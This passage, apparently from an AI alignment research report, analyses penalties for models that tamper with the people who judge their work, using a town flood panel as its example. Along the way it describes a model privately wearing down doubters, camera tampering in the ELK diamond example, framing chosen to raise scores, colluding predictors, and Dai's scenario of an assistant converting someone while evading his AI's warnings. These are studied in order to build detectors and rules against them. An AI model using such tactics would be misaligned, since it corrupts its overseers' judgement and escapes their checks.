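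Discarding the score seems better than penalising the model for what others did. The town has to wait another month, and a model with a weak plan might benefit from a second chance, but neither problem is as serious as rewarding the model for cutting the panel off.

### Tampering found after training

The penalty affects the model only if the model is trained on the zero. Roger and colleagues expect that overseers will usually have to judge an AI's actions soon after they happen, perhaps within a week. The flood panel already takes a month, and a resident might not mention the model's private messages until a year later. By then, training on the 0.9 will have made the model more likely to tamper.

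Developers can still put the case into a later round of training with a score of 0. ARC's 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is about recognising when a model produces a familiar result for an unfamiliar reason. One example is a model that behaves well in training but turns against people after release. If a detector flags the change, the developers can shut the model down and retrain it on that case. Roger and colleagues also accept that some tampering will get through at first, as long as their methods improve in response to the failures and eventually eliminate it.

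This is reasonable when each failure is tolerable. ARC warns that it may not be enough when the stakes are high, because even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic or nobody can judge the flagged case properly. The town has a milder version of this problem if it has already built the embankments. Roger and colleagues suggest training the AI to predict what the measurements would show, so that overseers can assess an action before anyone carries it out. They caution that the predictions and the detector might fail together, especially if the system that makes the predictions is colluding with the one that acts.

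### Revised scores

Developers could revise scores when investigators discover tampering later. Suppose investigators catch 30% of tampering immediately and half of the rest within a year, for a total of 65%. If honest work scores 0.6, tampering scores 1 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the required detection rate is 43%. The immediate rate is below that, but the total is well above it. To benefit from the later discoveries, developers would have to retrain a copy of the model saved before the mistaken reward, using the corrected score, or add enough corrected cases to later training to outweigh the old ones.

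But revising scores later also gives the model more people to influence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) explains that a system that maximises a reward while still learning it from people can gain by influencing their feedback. If investigators can change last year's score, a model that plans far enough ahead can gain by deleting messages or persuading residents not to complain. If the score is final at the end of the month, the model gains nothing from influencing anyone afterwards, but tampering discovered later goes unpunished.

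Appeals against false alarms involve a similar trade-off. The detector that flags 56% of honest work has to catch 73.6% of tampering. If an appeal board cleared half of the flagged honest cases and no guilty ones, the required catch rate would fall to 56.8%. If it also cleared a tenth of the guilty cases, the detector would have to catch 63.1%, still below 73.6%. The board would have to decide from the records without hearing from the model, because otherwise the model could try to win over the board too.

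## The case for detecting tampering without defining human values

The penalty cancels a score without anyone having to work out what the plan deserved. But the detector still has to determine whether the panel's deliberation went wrong, which might seem to require a view of what the panel should have concluded. Developers have no such view to give it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that people have struggled for years, perhaps millennia, with the fact that no concise set of precise rules captures morality.

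Courts have a way around a similar problem. When a court learns that someone bribed a juror, it can throw out the verdict without deciding whether the defendant was guilty. For the flood panel, the same reasoning has four steps:

1. What the residents should conclude about a plan is one question.
2. What caused them to reach their conclusion is another.
3. People can sometimes discover the cause of a conclusion when they can't tell whether the conclusion is right.
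4. The penalty depends only on the cause.

If all four steps hold, a detector can identify tampering without a theory of what people value. Residents who have argued for years about whether to protect houses or farmland first could still agree that the model privately told each doubter that their neighbours found them obstructive.

The argument depends mainly on step 3, because steps 1 and 2 only separate two questions and step 4 follows from how the penalty works. But step 3 is only sometimes true, which isn't enough for training. Training favours whatever influence the detector misses, so people have to be able to discover the cause in the cases a model is likely to produce. They also have to recognise the cause as improper. A log may show that a resident changed their vote after talking to the model, but that alone doesn't show whether the model informed them or wore them down.

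### Asking why a result looks right

*Eliciting latent knowledge* introduces the question of causes with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI protects the diamond with sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow, so people judge each sequence by the camera picture the AI predicts. A sequence that keeps the diamond safe can lead to the same picture as one that tampers with the camera. In some sense the AI knows which is which, because it had to work out what would happen in the room to predict the picture. If it honestly reported that the diamond would be gone, people could reject the sequence without understanding how the diamond was taken.

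Narrow elicitation is limited to questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was going on. Suppose a camera shows healthy, happy people. The ordinary explanation is that the people are living normal lives and the camera is recording them. But the camera might be pointed at a film, the people might be actors, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. In each of these cases, the scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. The AI doesn't have to explain what was done, and could even attribute the scene to chance, as long as it doesn't give the ordinary explanation.

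A question about how something came about can be clearer than a question about what it is. Suppose an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch. People could debate whether the object is a strawberry, because nobody has defined which arrangements of atoms count. It is easier to answer whether someone picked it from a strawberry plant. If the plant's origin is in doubt, people can ask about the plant it came from, and so on back to one that was growing before the AI did anything unusual. Christiano, Cotra and Xu hope to establish in a similar way that human reflection is working properly. For the flood panel, this would mean tracing each vote back through meetings, documents and conversations to what the resident believed before the model arrived.

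The people who ask don't need a correct theory either. Some people might believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party because a poisoner with the guest list targeted them, the AI should not tell these people that miasma was responsible. Their theory is wrong, but it still identifies something real, the way illness usually spreads at parties, which doesn't include poisoning.

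Narrow elicitation works only where people have some explanation in mind. Suppose a machine in Bob's brain controls his answers. If someone asks him for the capital of France and he says "Paris", they assume he learned this and remembers it. The machine makes that explanation false, so narrow elicitation should reveal it. If they ask for a random number and he says "7", they have no explanation beyond chance. The machine contradicts nothing they believed, so narrow elicitation should not reveal it. Similarly, if a resident says a table of flood levels convinced them but they never read it, the method might reveal this. It would probably not reveal that months of slightly gloomier messages had made the resident more cautious if nobody, including the resident, had a view about where that caution came from.

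ARC's proposal to flag familiar results with unfamiliar causes also applies to the vault. A robber might swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture would stay the same, but not for the usual reason, which is that light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. This would be true even if the fake matched the original atom for atom.

An unusual cause may be a good one. If the examples of normal operation contain no attempted robberies, the method might flag a clever new defence as readily as a tampered camera. A panel that changed its mind after seeing the first working model of its river would look equally abnormal. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is still there, whereas a robber has to fool each sensor separately. It isn't obvious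 what the second sensor would be for a panel's deliberation.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher writes that the hope of detecting results that look good for the wrong reasons sounds sensible in English, but that no one has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has paused most of its work on the idea while it studies why models perform well. So there is good reason to think that questions about causes are often clearer than questions about values, but much less reason to think that a machine can already answer the questions about causes.

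### Letting later people decide

Even if a detector could trace every cause, it would establish only that nobody had tampered. Somebody still has to decide which outcomes are good. *Indirect normativity* is the idea of defining a good outcome as whatever certain people would conclude under suitable conditions, so that nobody has to write the answer down in advance. *Eliciting latent knowledge* sketches a version that uses a chain of trusted people:

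1. The AI considers many possible futures and the people in them. One might be its user tomorrow if the AI locks the door tonight, and another the same user if it doesn't.
2. The user asks narrow questions about what happened to these people and chooses the one they would most trust to make decisions. If one of them missed a meal and the other did not, the user would probably choose the one who ate.
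3. That person chooses a successor in the same way, and the chain continues for a long time. The people don't exist yet, so the AI has to predict their choices.
4. The AI picks its present action by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like it.

At each link in the chain, someone only has to judge what happens over about a day. The present user doesn't need to know whether an alien form of life would matter morally, because someone much further along can decide that, using concepts nobody has today.

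In 2012, Christiano suggested defining an AI's goal by a computation about hypothetical people that would take far too long to run. One worry was that even a powerful AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The later version mostly needs easier predictions, about people living in the real world under the AI's protection. The AI has to keep people safe, gather resources useful for many purposes, and wait for instructions, which doesn't require foreseeing the last person's opinions in any detail. Almost any future person would be unhappy to find that they had lost control of their affairs, so the AI can plan to avoid that without knowing what they will want to do with that control.

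The scheme assumes that keeping people safe is compatible with gathering resources, that people are content to wait, and that both they and the AI can reason about the situation at a basic level. Small mistakes could also add up along the chain. If each daily choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going seriously wrong, a chain lasting a century would have about a 97% chance of at least one such mistake. Christiano, Cotra and Xu answer that people already take this risk, since every day's decisions affect who they will be tomorrow. They also say it isn't clear that the chain leads anywhere good. The comparison with life without AI seems fair, but it doesn't make the chain safe.

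In an online discussion with Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, Christiano used a cruder example to explain what such a scheme would require. An AI shuts a group of people in a secure box with food and housing, acquires as much power as it can while protecting the box, and asks them after 100 years what to do next. Only the people in the box survive, and Christiano did not recommend the plan. He argued that the AI would need to understand what it means to keep the box secure and to give the people inside real control, but would not need to solve the philosophical problems they were there to think about. Dai doubted that even "secure" would be easy to define.

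The flood panel is a small version of the same arrangement. The town doesn't tell the model how to weigh houses against farmland, because the residents decide that, and the penalty is meant to protect them while they do. Indirect normativity therefore explains why protecting deliberation could be enough, but it isn't evidence that anyone can protect it, because the chain relies on the protection that a detector is supposed to provide.

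The idea remains part of the thinking at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, finds a local version most plausible. In this version, an AI helps its user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. The AI would also have to earn its reward by improving the world rather than by influencing the person who judges it, so the judge must be separate from the people the AI can affect. The researcher calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and does not expect to be able to test methods for it for years.

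### The paperclip advert

The chain is weak because someone who looks at themselves a day from now can tell whether they have eaten, but may not notice that a clever acquaintance has changed how they will think in five years. The advert that eventually makes its viewer love paperclips works in this way. Christiano, Cotra and Xu acknowledge that narrow elicitation can't reveal this kind of influence, because it doesn't distinguish random events from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

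The proposed answer relies on such manipulation being "rare by default". Hardly any adverts would make a person favour paperclips by accident, so when a person sees one that does, it is because someone searched for an advert with that effect.

Suppose that the viewer could have seen any of 1,000 adverts, and that in advance they had no reason to prefer one to another. Each advert leads to a different version of the viewer five years later. The version who saw the marketer's advert gives a world full of paperclips a score of 1, and the other 999 give it 0.05. An AI that asks only the version who actually exists will conclude that paperclips are excellent. An AI that averages over all the versions gets

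(1 × 1 + 999 × 0.05) / 1,000 ≈ 0.051

and will prefer almost any ordinary alternative. It reaches this result without finding out which advert did the damage or how.

The average therefore discounts an odd verdict, but it doesn't detect manipulation. It would give the same low score if the one unusual viewer had come across a rare but sound argument. It could even favour the wrong conclusion if people reasoned well only in the air they were used to, a problem the authors raise. A tampering penalty needs a finding that someone tampered, so an odd verdict alone would justify an investigation but not a score of zero.

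The town could still use the average directly. Suppose it convenes 20 panels to consider the embankments. In 19 of them, the residents deliberate undisturbed and give the plan 0.6. In the other, the model wears down the doubters and the plan gets 0.9. The average is 0.615, so wearing down the doubters raises the score by only 0.015 and leaves it below the 0.7 that upstream storage would earn.

This works only if the influences on the other panels were not selected for their effect on the panels' judgements. If a model that has learned to wear down doubters advises all 20 panels, they may all give the embankments 0.9, and the average will then be 0.9 too. The comparison panels would need an adviser that training had not shaped in this way, such as a copy of the model from before it was trained on any panel's scores.

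Outside attackers complicate the comparison further. To discount the marketer's advert, the AI has to consider the other adverts the marketer could have chosen, as well as the actions it could have taken itself. The authors hope that an AI as capable as the attacker could do this. But they add that an AI might know an attacker was at work without being able to work out the attacker's options. They regard their whole approach to subtle manipulation as a best guess that needs much more work.

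### Matching the attacker's skill

Christiano has also argued that a defender might recognise a manipulative message directly. In another exchange with Dai, he suggested that this takes about as much skill as making the message. The argument is clearest when the attacker works by search. For example, an attacker might draft 1,000 messages, predict how each would affect the target, and send the one with the strongest effect. A defender who is equally good at predicting effects would expect the same result from that message, and would have only one message to assess rather than 1,000.

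If the message would lead someone to a false belief, the defender can explain the error. If it contains a threat, the defender can help the person respond as they had decided to respond to threats. Christiano preferred to examine the effects of a message rather than guess whether the sender was malicious. That suits a training penalty, because a model can influence people harmfully without intending to.

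He then considered a simple case in which an AI treats a person's conclusion as evidence about the right answer. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker cannot shift the AI's belief in a direction the attacker can predict, because the AI accounts for the effect of the attacker's message before deciding how much weight to give the person's conclusion.

Suppose an AI advises the town on whether to build the embankments. The right answer is either yes or no, and the AI considers both equally likely before the panel votes. An undisturbed panel is right 80% of the time, so the AI should believe that yes is right with 80% probability if such a panel votes yes, and with 20% probability if it votes no.

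An attacker who wants the embankments now sends the residents a message. After reading it, they vote yes 90% of the time when yes is right and 70% of the time when no is right. Overall, they vote yes 80% of the time. If the AI knows about the message and its effect, it should believe that yes is right with probability

after a yes: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.5625

after a no: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.25

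An AI that allows for the message has an average belief of 0.8 × 0.5625 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is where it started. An AI that ignored the message would still believe 0.8 after a yes and 0.2 after a no, so its average belief would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The attacker therefore gains 0.18 on average, but only if the AI ignores the message.

A helpful message would not change the average either. Suppose a clear explanation of the river leads the panel to the right answer 90% of the time, whichever answer that is. The last column of the table below shows how often the AI would be right if it always chose the answer it considered more likely.

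| Panel | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no | Average belief | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 80% |
| After the attacker's message | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 60% |
| After a helpful explanation | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 90% |

The attacker's message has made the panel's verdict much less informative without changing the AI's average belief. With no panel, the AI would be right half the time, so the message has removed two thirds of the benefit of asking the residents. That would suit an attacker who only wanted the town to decide badly.

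The attacker may also gain if the town has to make a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the town builds whenever the AI thinks yes is more likely than no. With an undisturbed panel, it builds half the time. After the attacker's message, it builds 80% of the time, because even a discounted yes leaves the AI's belief above 0.5. If the town instead requires a belief of at least 0.6, it never builds after the message, and the attacker ends up worse off. The argument therefore holds for the average belief but not for every decision based on it.

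How much a model in training benefits from sending the attacker's message depends on what developers reward. If they count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, sending it raises the model's average score from 0.5 to 0.8. If they use the AI's corrected belief as the reward instead, the average stays at 0.5. This correction removes the gain, whereas a tampering penalty would leave the model with a lower score than if it had not sent the message. Both require knowing that the model sent it.

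### When the defender knows less

The calculation assumes that the defender knows what the attacker knows. Suppose instead that the AI can't tell whether the residents have read the message and puts the chance at 50%. It should then believe that yes is right with probability about 0.65 after a yes and 0.21 after a no. When the attacker does send the message, the AI's average belief rises to about 0.57. So partial knowledge still removes most of the attacker's gain of 0.18.

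Parity between attacker and defender seems easiest to arrange when the possible attacker is the model being trained. Developers can use a copy of the model as the defender and give it access to all the model's messages. The copy will be about as good at predicting the messages' effects, although it may not report them honestly. An outside attacker may know things about the residents that no defender knows. Christiano listed this as a complication, along with the lack of any definition of ideal deliberation and the fact that a helpful AI would not simply treat its user's judgement as evidence.

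A defender can also detect manipulation from repeated messages. Christiano considered an attacker who drafts several messages that a person might naturally have written and always sends the one that best supports a fixed conclusion. The defender sees only that message, and at first can't tell manipulation from chance. Suppose honest messages favour yes and no equally often, and the attacker, who wants yes, picks the best of four drafts. About 94% of the attacker's messages then favour yes. If the defender starts with a 50% suspicion of manipulation, five yes messages in a row raise it to about 96%.

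This test is much weaker if the evidence really supports yes. If 90% of honest messages favour yes, the same five messages raise the suspicion only to about 63%. Christiano recognised that a defender might not be able to tell a surprising run of messages from a reasonable case for the conclusion. He thought this could happen only when the right answer depended on something that other people knew and the user and their AI did not, or when the user and AI had chosen to rely on other people's judgement.

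### What would have happened otherwise

The paperclip average and the parity argument both rely on counterfactual claims about how people would have judged if something else had happened. An AI that plans by comparing many possible actions already predicts the results of each, so it may be able to answer counterfactual questions about its own behaviour. It is harder to answer questions about what other agents, including future copies of the AI, might have done. Christiano, Cotra and Xu expect that this could remain an open problem even if researchers got AI systems to answer narrow questions honestly.

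The town can replace some of these predictions with experiments by running a second panel that receives no messages from the model. This takes another month of residents' time, and the second panel's votes show what similar people would have decided, not what the original residents would have. But over many plans, it could show which kinds of message change verdicts, and by how much. These results would be more reliable than an AI's guess about what would have happened without the messages.

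### Trusting undisturbed judges

In the example, the AI needed to know how often the panel votes yes when the right answer is no. Events eventually answer some questions, as when a flood shows whether a wall was high enough. But no event will show whether the town should have protected farmland before houses.

A detector could distinguish the two messages without knowing the right answer for any plan, by using a second panel that judges every plan without hearing the message. If the two panels make their mistakes independently, a panel that has heard the attacker's message would approve 74% of the plans that the second panel rejects, compared with 26% for a panel that has heard the helpful explanation. The detector could therefore tell the messages apart by how often they reverse a rejection.

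But the detector would then depend on people judging soundly when nobody disturbs them. If every panel in the town had the same prejudice against the south bank, an explanation that corrected it would reverse many rejections and look like the attacker's message. The case for a value-free detector therefore still requires a value judgement about the conditions in which people can be trusted to work out what they should want, though this is a smaller judgement than a complete account of what that is.

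That is still much easier than defining human values, because people who disagree about farmland may agree that a panel should hear both sides and that nobody should bully its members. They may not agree about subtler kinds of influence, and Dai doubted that an AI could tell an ordinary conversation about morality from one designed to reach a fixed conclusion.

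## Whether tampering can be told from legitimate persuasion

The flood panel meets so that people can change one another's minds, and a model that changed nobody's mind would be of little use to it. A detector therefore can't treat all influence as tampering. It has to separate influence that helps the residents reach their own considered view from influence that replaces it, and making that distinction may itself be a judgement about values. If so, developers who hoped to avoid defining what people value would have to do it when they built the detector.

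The objection is weak in the case of the private messages that wore down the doubters, because hardly anyone would defend them as legitimate persuasion. It is much stronger when the model uses arguments.

### An argument that passes for conversation

Dai put the problem to Christiano as an instruction someone might give an AI assistant. The assistant must talk with Christiano in its owner's name, for years if necessary, until he adopts a particular religion, ideology or moral theory and starts spreading it to his friends. It must do this without setting off warnings from Christiano's own AI. The assistant can hold what looks like an ordinary conversation about right and wrong, choosing each remark for its effect, without using threats or false facts.

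Christiano's remedy for a message that leads someone into error was to explain the error. Dai answered that the error might be philosophical, and that the listener and the listener's AI might both be unable to find it. No measurement can settle whether a town owes more to its farming families than to newcomers, the way a gauge can settle the height of a river, and philosophers don't agree on which kinds of reasoning about such claims are reliable.

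When first raising the problem, Dai also sketched a filter that did not need to find an error. Each person's AI would model what their friends might naturally say and treat surprising remarks as a sign that an attacker had already manipulated the friend. But people also change their minds for good reasons, so the model would have to predict those changes too. Someone who reached an unexpected view by honest thought might be warned by their own AI that mentioning it could get them blocked. Moral progress would then depend more on what the filters allowed than on what people thought.

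For example, suppose, using made-up figures, that everyone who adopts a new moral view explains it to five others, and 30% of them accept it. Each convert then produces 1.5 more, and the view spreads. If filters block 40% of the explanations, each convert produces only 0.9 more, and the view dies out whether or not it is right. Dai added that people might be unable to work together to repair bad filters, because anyone who proposed a change could be an attacker.

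Christiano said this was not the kind of filter he had in mind, though he accepted that in Dai's case his own approach of examining a message's effects would look a lot like it. His main reply was that people could postpone hard moral questions until a period of very fast technological change was over. In the meantime, their AIs could decline to treat remarks from untrusted people as evidence about what is good, and rely on carefully chosen sources for new moral ideas. He worried that people would instead keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them.

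The flood panel has less room to postpone, because a flood could come first. The residents could come close by ranking houses, farmland and cost before the model arrives and then keeping to that ranking, so that the model could influence only their beliefs about the river. But people often find out what they care about by looking at particular plans. A resident who ranked farmland last may not have realised that this would end a neighbour's farm. A fixed ranking would stop the model from manipulating the residents' priorities, but it would also stop residents from changing them after a discovery like this.

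Christiano's other reply was that repeated errors in one direction would reveal the manipulation. But a strong case can look the same to a defender who never sees the attacker's discarded drafts. Developers are better placed than most defenders because they can produce the missing drafts. They could take a copy of the model from before it was trained on the panel's scores, have it write 100 messages to the same resident, and predict the effect of each. If three of the trained model's messages in a row would have ranked among the ten most persuasive, luck is an unlikely explanation, since the chance of that happening by luck is about 1 in 1,000.

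This would show only that training had selected the messages for their effect. A clear explanation of the river would also rank near the top, and training would have selected it for the same reason.

### The same numbers with a different story

In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, it seems natural to side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same numbers but a different story. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. At first, she dislikes nudges as much as the original Bob disliked conspiracy theories. Once a nudge has energised her, she wants more of them, even on days when she is tired again. Here it seems natural to trust the influenced Diana, although some people would say that the tired Diana has a right to stay on the couch.

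A rule based only on the scores, the available actions and the ways people change has to treat Bob and Diana alike. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that starts at random in one of the two situations. If it should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, any such rule will lead to the wrong action in one of them. One could object that the scores leave out whatever makes the cases different, and that a fuller description would include it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this gap, but they doubt that developers could ever learn everything relevant from people and include it in the scores.

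Their comparison of eight rules for judging a system's behaviour leads to the same difficulty:

| Whose scores count | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person at each step | Converts Bob if the system plans at least three steps ahead |
| The person at the end | Converts Bob even when there is only one step |
| The person at the start | Keeps a believer believing, and pushes the would-be poet into a life he hates |
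| The person as they would have been at each step without the system | Still pushes the would-be poet, and gives up on helping people improve their views |
| The person at each step, with a ban on changing how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| The person now, with no thought for later steps | Chooses clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose, and the system may still turn the person into someone else |
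| Every version of the person, each with a veto | Leaves both Bob and Diana alone |

The veto rule is the most interesting for a detector, because Carroll and colleagues designed it to allow influence that is clearly good. The system may act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as inaction. Among the options that pass, the system picks one that could not be improved for any version without making another worse off. The tired Diana vetoes every nudge, so the trainer never speaks to her. On the flood panel, a resident who didn't want a lecture could veto the explanation before hearing it.

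Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either build systems that do very little or decide which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a general theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

Their result is less of a problem for a detector than for a scoring rule, because their model treats influence as a single action with no content, whereas the town's detector can read what the AI wrote. It might find that the trainer truthfully told Diana that she usually feels better after a run, and that Bob's conspiracy theories were invented. Somebody still has to decide that truthfulness is the difference that matters. Most people would agree that it is, but checking for truthfulness doesn't help with Dai's assistant, which need not say anything a fact-checker could mark as false.

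### Normal air is unusual

To avoid judging content, a detector could look for verdicts that arise only in unusual conditions. The average over possible adverts in *Eliciting latent knowledge* works this way, since only the viewer who saw the marketer's advert came to love paperclips. *Eliciting latent knowledge* also gives a counterexample. Suppose that people reason well only in air of the composition and pressure they are adapted to. In slightly different air they feel fine, but their judgement slowly deteriorates, and by the time it is badly impaired an observer can no longer see that anything is wrong.

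Say that an AI considers 100 possible atmospheres, and that people stay sane in only one of them. The sane people give a bad plan 0.2 and the other 99 versions give it 0.9. The average is

(1 × 0.2 + 99 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.893

The AI would conclude that the plan is excellent and that the people breathing normal air are outliers. Normal air and the paperclip advert are both rare conditions followed by rare verdicts, so the average doesn't show that the advert ruins judgement while normal air makes it possible.

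Christiano, Cotra and Xu would use the average but let the AI override it in favour of the conditions most like those people are adapted to. They avoid favouring whatever would happen by default, because clever manipulators may already have shaped it. The AI wouldn't need to know why strange air is harmful. When unsure, it could slow changes down or shield people from some of them. They treat such harm as a separate problem from manipulation, since nobody is trying to outwit the AI, and they expect fairly simple reasoning and a slow, cautious approach to be good enough at first.

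Similarity to the past is a plausible standard for air but harder to apply to a meeting. A month of deliberation with an adviser that has read every study of the river and answers in seconds has no precedent, while gossip, deference to landowners and fear of the neighbours are familiar. Also, few of the ways a meeting can go involve careful discussion. The standard would protect the residents' sleep and meals, but someone would have to choose which of their other habits to protect.

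### What philosophers mean by manipulation

It would help to define manipulation by its process, because a detector could then examine how an influence worked and ignore where it led. Manipulation, as philosophers use the term, includes much of what this report calls tampering and some of what it calls misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposed definitions into three families and finds serious problems with each.

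Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal messages and hypnosis but misses nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulation, such as guilt trips. If the definition is widened to any influence that is not rational, it includes graphic warnings about smoking and a smart suit worn to a job interview. Others define manipulation as trickery that gives people false beliefs, unsuitable emotions or a distorted sense of what is important. This covers Iago's deception of Othello but not a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. It also requires a standard for which emotions are suitable, and residents who disagree about floods may disagree about how much to fear one. A third group defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which covers nagging but not pure misdirection.

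Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers more cases than either alone, but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the encyclopedia discusses, argues that no set of conditions can define manipulation, and that it shades into other kinds of influence without a clear boundary.

Even a choice of words can be hard to classify. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% fatality rate, though the two are the same. A model that describes an embankment has to say either that it protects 95% of homes or that it leaves 5% exposed, or at least put one of these first. The choice isn't harmless just because the residents will hear some framing whatever happens. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but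 a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door is still at fault. A model trained on the panel's scores will tend towards whichever framing scores better, which is closer to the deliberate bump than to the accidental ones.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden, contrary to a popular view. One of his examples is a woman working in online marketing who sees more and more adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. He also argues that if manipulation had to be hidden, whether it took place would depend on how alert the victim was. The campaign against the doubters would stop counting as manipulation once the doubters saw through it, even if they were too discouraged to come back.

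In his own definition, someone manipulates you if two things are true:

- They aim to get you to do, think or feel something by some method.
- They disregard whether the method reveals to you any reasons you might have for it.

A car salesman might appeal to a buyer's pride whether or not the appeal tells the buyer anything about why the car is worth having. Klenk first called this "careless" influence, but later, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, preferred "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested lazy people when many manipulators are clever and plan thoroughly.

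### A definition applied to the panel

Klenk's definition looks promising for a detector because it doesn't assume that manipulation is wrong or mention what anyone ought to value. The table below applies it and three of the other accounts to four things the model might do. The answers are rough, and philosophers could contest several of them.

| What the model does | Hidden | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
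|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells each doubter privately, and truthfully, that the neighbours find them obstructive | Partly | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Urges the whole panel to approve, every day | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chooses the framing that scores better | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Explains the river clearly, because that scores better | No | No | No | Yes |

Because of the last row, the definition doesn't distinguish manipulative messages from legitimate ones. Training reinforced the clear explanation because it raised the score, and would have reinforced it just as much if it had raised the score without revealing any reasons. If selection by training counts as an aim, everything the model learned to say from the panel's scores is manipulation, including its best work. If only a conscious aim counts, perhaps nothing it says is manipulation, since a model can learn to influence people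 without intending to.

One repair is to ask the question about the message instead of the sender. The town could show one trial panel an explanation of upstream storage with the river's real measurements, and show another panel the same explanation with measurements altered so that the storage would fail. If both panels approved equally often, something other than the reasons must have persuaded them. The town would be looking for a gap like the one in the earlier calculation, where an undisturbed panel voted yes 60 percentage points more often when yes was right than when it was wrong. A helpful explanation raised that gap to 80 points, and the attacker's message cut it to 20.

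This works only where there is a fact to alter. An argument that farming families have the stronger claim, for example, contains no measurements to swap.

Klenk also doesn't think an act is wrong just because it is manipulative. His definition covers parents who steer small children and officials who arrange choices to benefit the people making them, and he suspects that manipulation is often permissible, at least with young children. A detector built on his definition would need a second judgement about which manipulation to punish.

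### Rules that opponents can share

Without a full theory of values, the town can still penalise the kinds of influence that nearly everyone rejects, and leave the rest unclassified. If the model threatens a resident, fabricates a survey or arranges for someone to drug the coffee, people on both sides of the farmland dispute will want the score thrown out. The fabricated survey misleads residents without tampering with their deliberation, so it belongs to the separate check for misleading, but people object to it just as widely. They agree partly out of self-interest. Before a plan arrives, neither side knows which way the model will push, so both have reason to want limits on it.

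Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are similarly practical. Cass Sunstein doubts that any precise definition captures the everyday idea of manipulation, but he proposes a legal right against some forms of it, for which an approximate definition would be enough. Anne Barnhill suggests that in many practical disputes people can identify the feature of an influence that bothers them and ask whether influence with that feature is acceptable.

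The town could extend this approach by agreeing on rules of procedure before the model arrives:

- Every message from the model goes to the whole panel.
- The model discusses plans and never comments on residents.
- Each factual claim comes with a source that residents can look up.
- Critics of a plan get as much of the panel's time as the model does.
- The model's messages have a maximum length.

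The detector then has to determine whether the model broke a rule, which is usually much easier than determining whether it manipulated anyone. The campaign against the doubters breaks the first two rules, and an investigator could prove this from the logs without needing a view on floods. The length limit might also matter a great deal, because in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost its advantage over trained debaters when it had to write at human speed and length.

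Agreeing on the rules also lets the residents decide in advance how they are willing to have their minds changed. Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot directly express such wishes, because it scores the system's actions and not the change from one state of mind to another. They suggest that adding these wishes to the model could help capture which influence is legitimate.

These rules are not neutral. Upstream storage takes longer to explain than embankments do, so a length limit favours embankments. With private messages banned, a resident who is too shy to ask a basic question in front of everyone won't ask it. Weighing these drawbacks requires a value judgement, but the residents can make it without settling whether farmland matters more than houses, and they can change a rule for the next panel if it works badly.

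The flood example gives a rough idea of how much of the problem is left. Without a penalty, ideal training made wearing down the doubters 7.4 times as likely as honestly proposing upstream storage. If the penalty stops every breach of the rules, but open persuasion within them still moves the panel as much as AI moved opinion in the studies with debaters, then with β still at 0.1 the embankments become only about 1.5 times as likely as upstream storage presented without persuasion. In this example the rules remove most of the incentive, but the worse plan is still more likely unless the model argues equally well for the better one.

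The remaining difficulty is mostly with questions of value. If the panel is deciding whether a wall will hold, residents can check the sources, and the next flood may show who was right. But if it is deciding whether farmland matters more than houses, the model can obey every rule, cite only accurate sources, and still pick, from thousands of respectable arguments, the few that move these residents towards its plan. Good advocates also choose arguments to suit their audience, so a detector that gave the model a score of zero for this would have to give them zero too.

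## How well tampering can be detected

Researchers have tested detectors for altered sensors and records, for unusual processing inside a model, and for harmful influence on people. A detector may do well in one of these areas and be useless in another. The flood panel mainly needs to detect harmful influence, and the hard part of that is showing that a month of permitted messages wore someone down.

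### What a detector's score means

Many of these experiments report AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen tampered case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a tampering penalty needs a single threshold. The table below assumes that the detector's ratings of honest and tampered work follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the threshold flags 5% of honest work. The last column applies the break-even condition for the penalty, assuming that tampering the detector misses gets a score of 1.

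| AUROC | Tampering caught | Tampering doesn't pay if honest work scores above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 23% | 0.81 |
| 0.791 | 31% | 0.73 |
| 0.852 | 43% | 0.60 |
| 0.936 | 69% | 0.32 |
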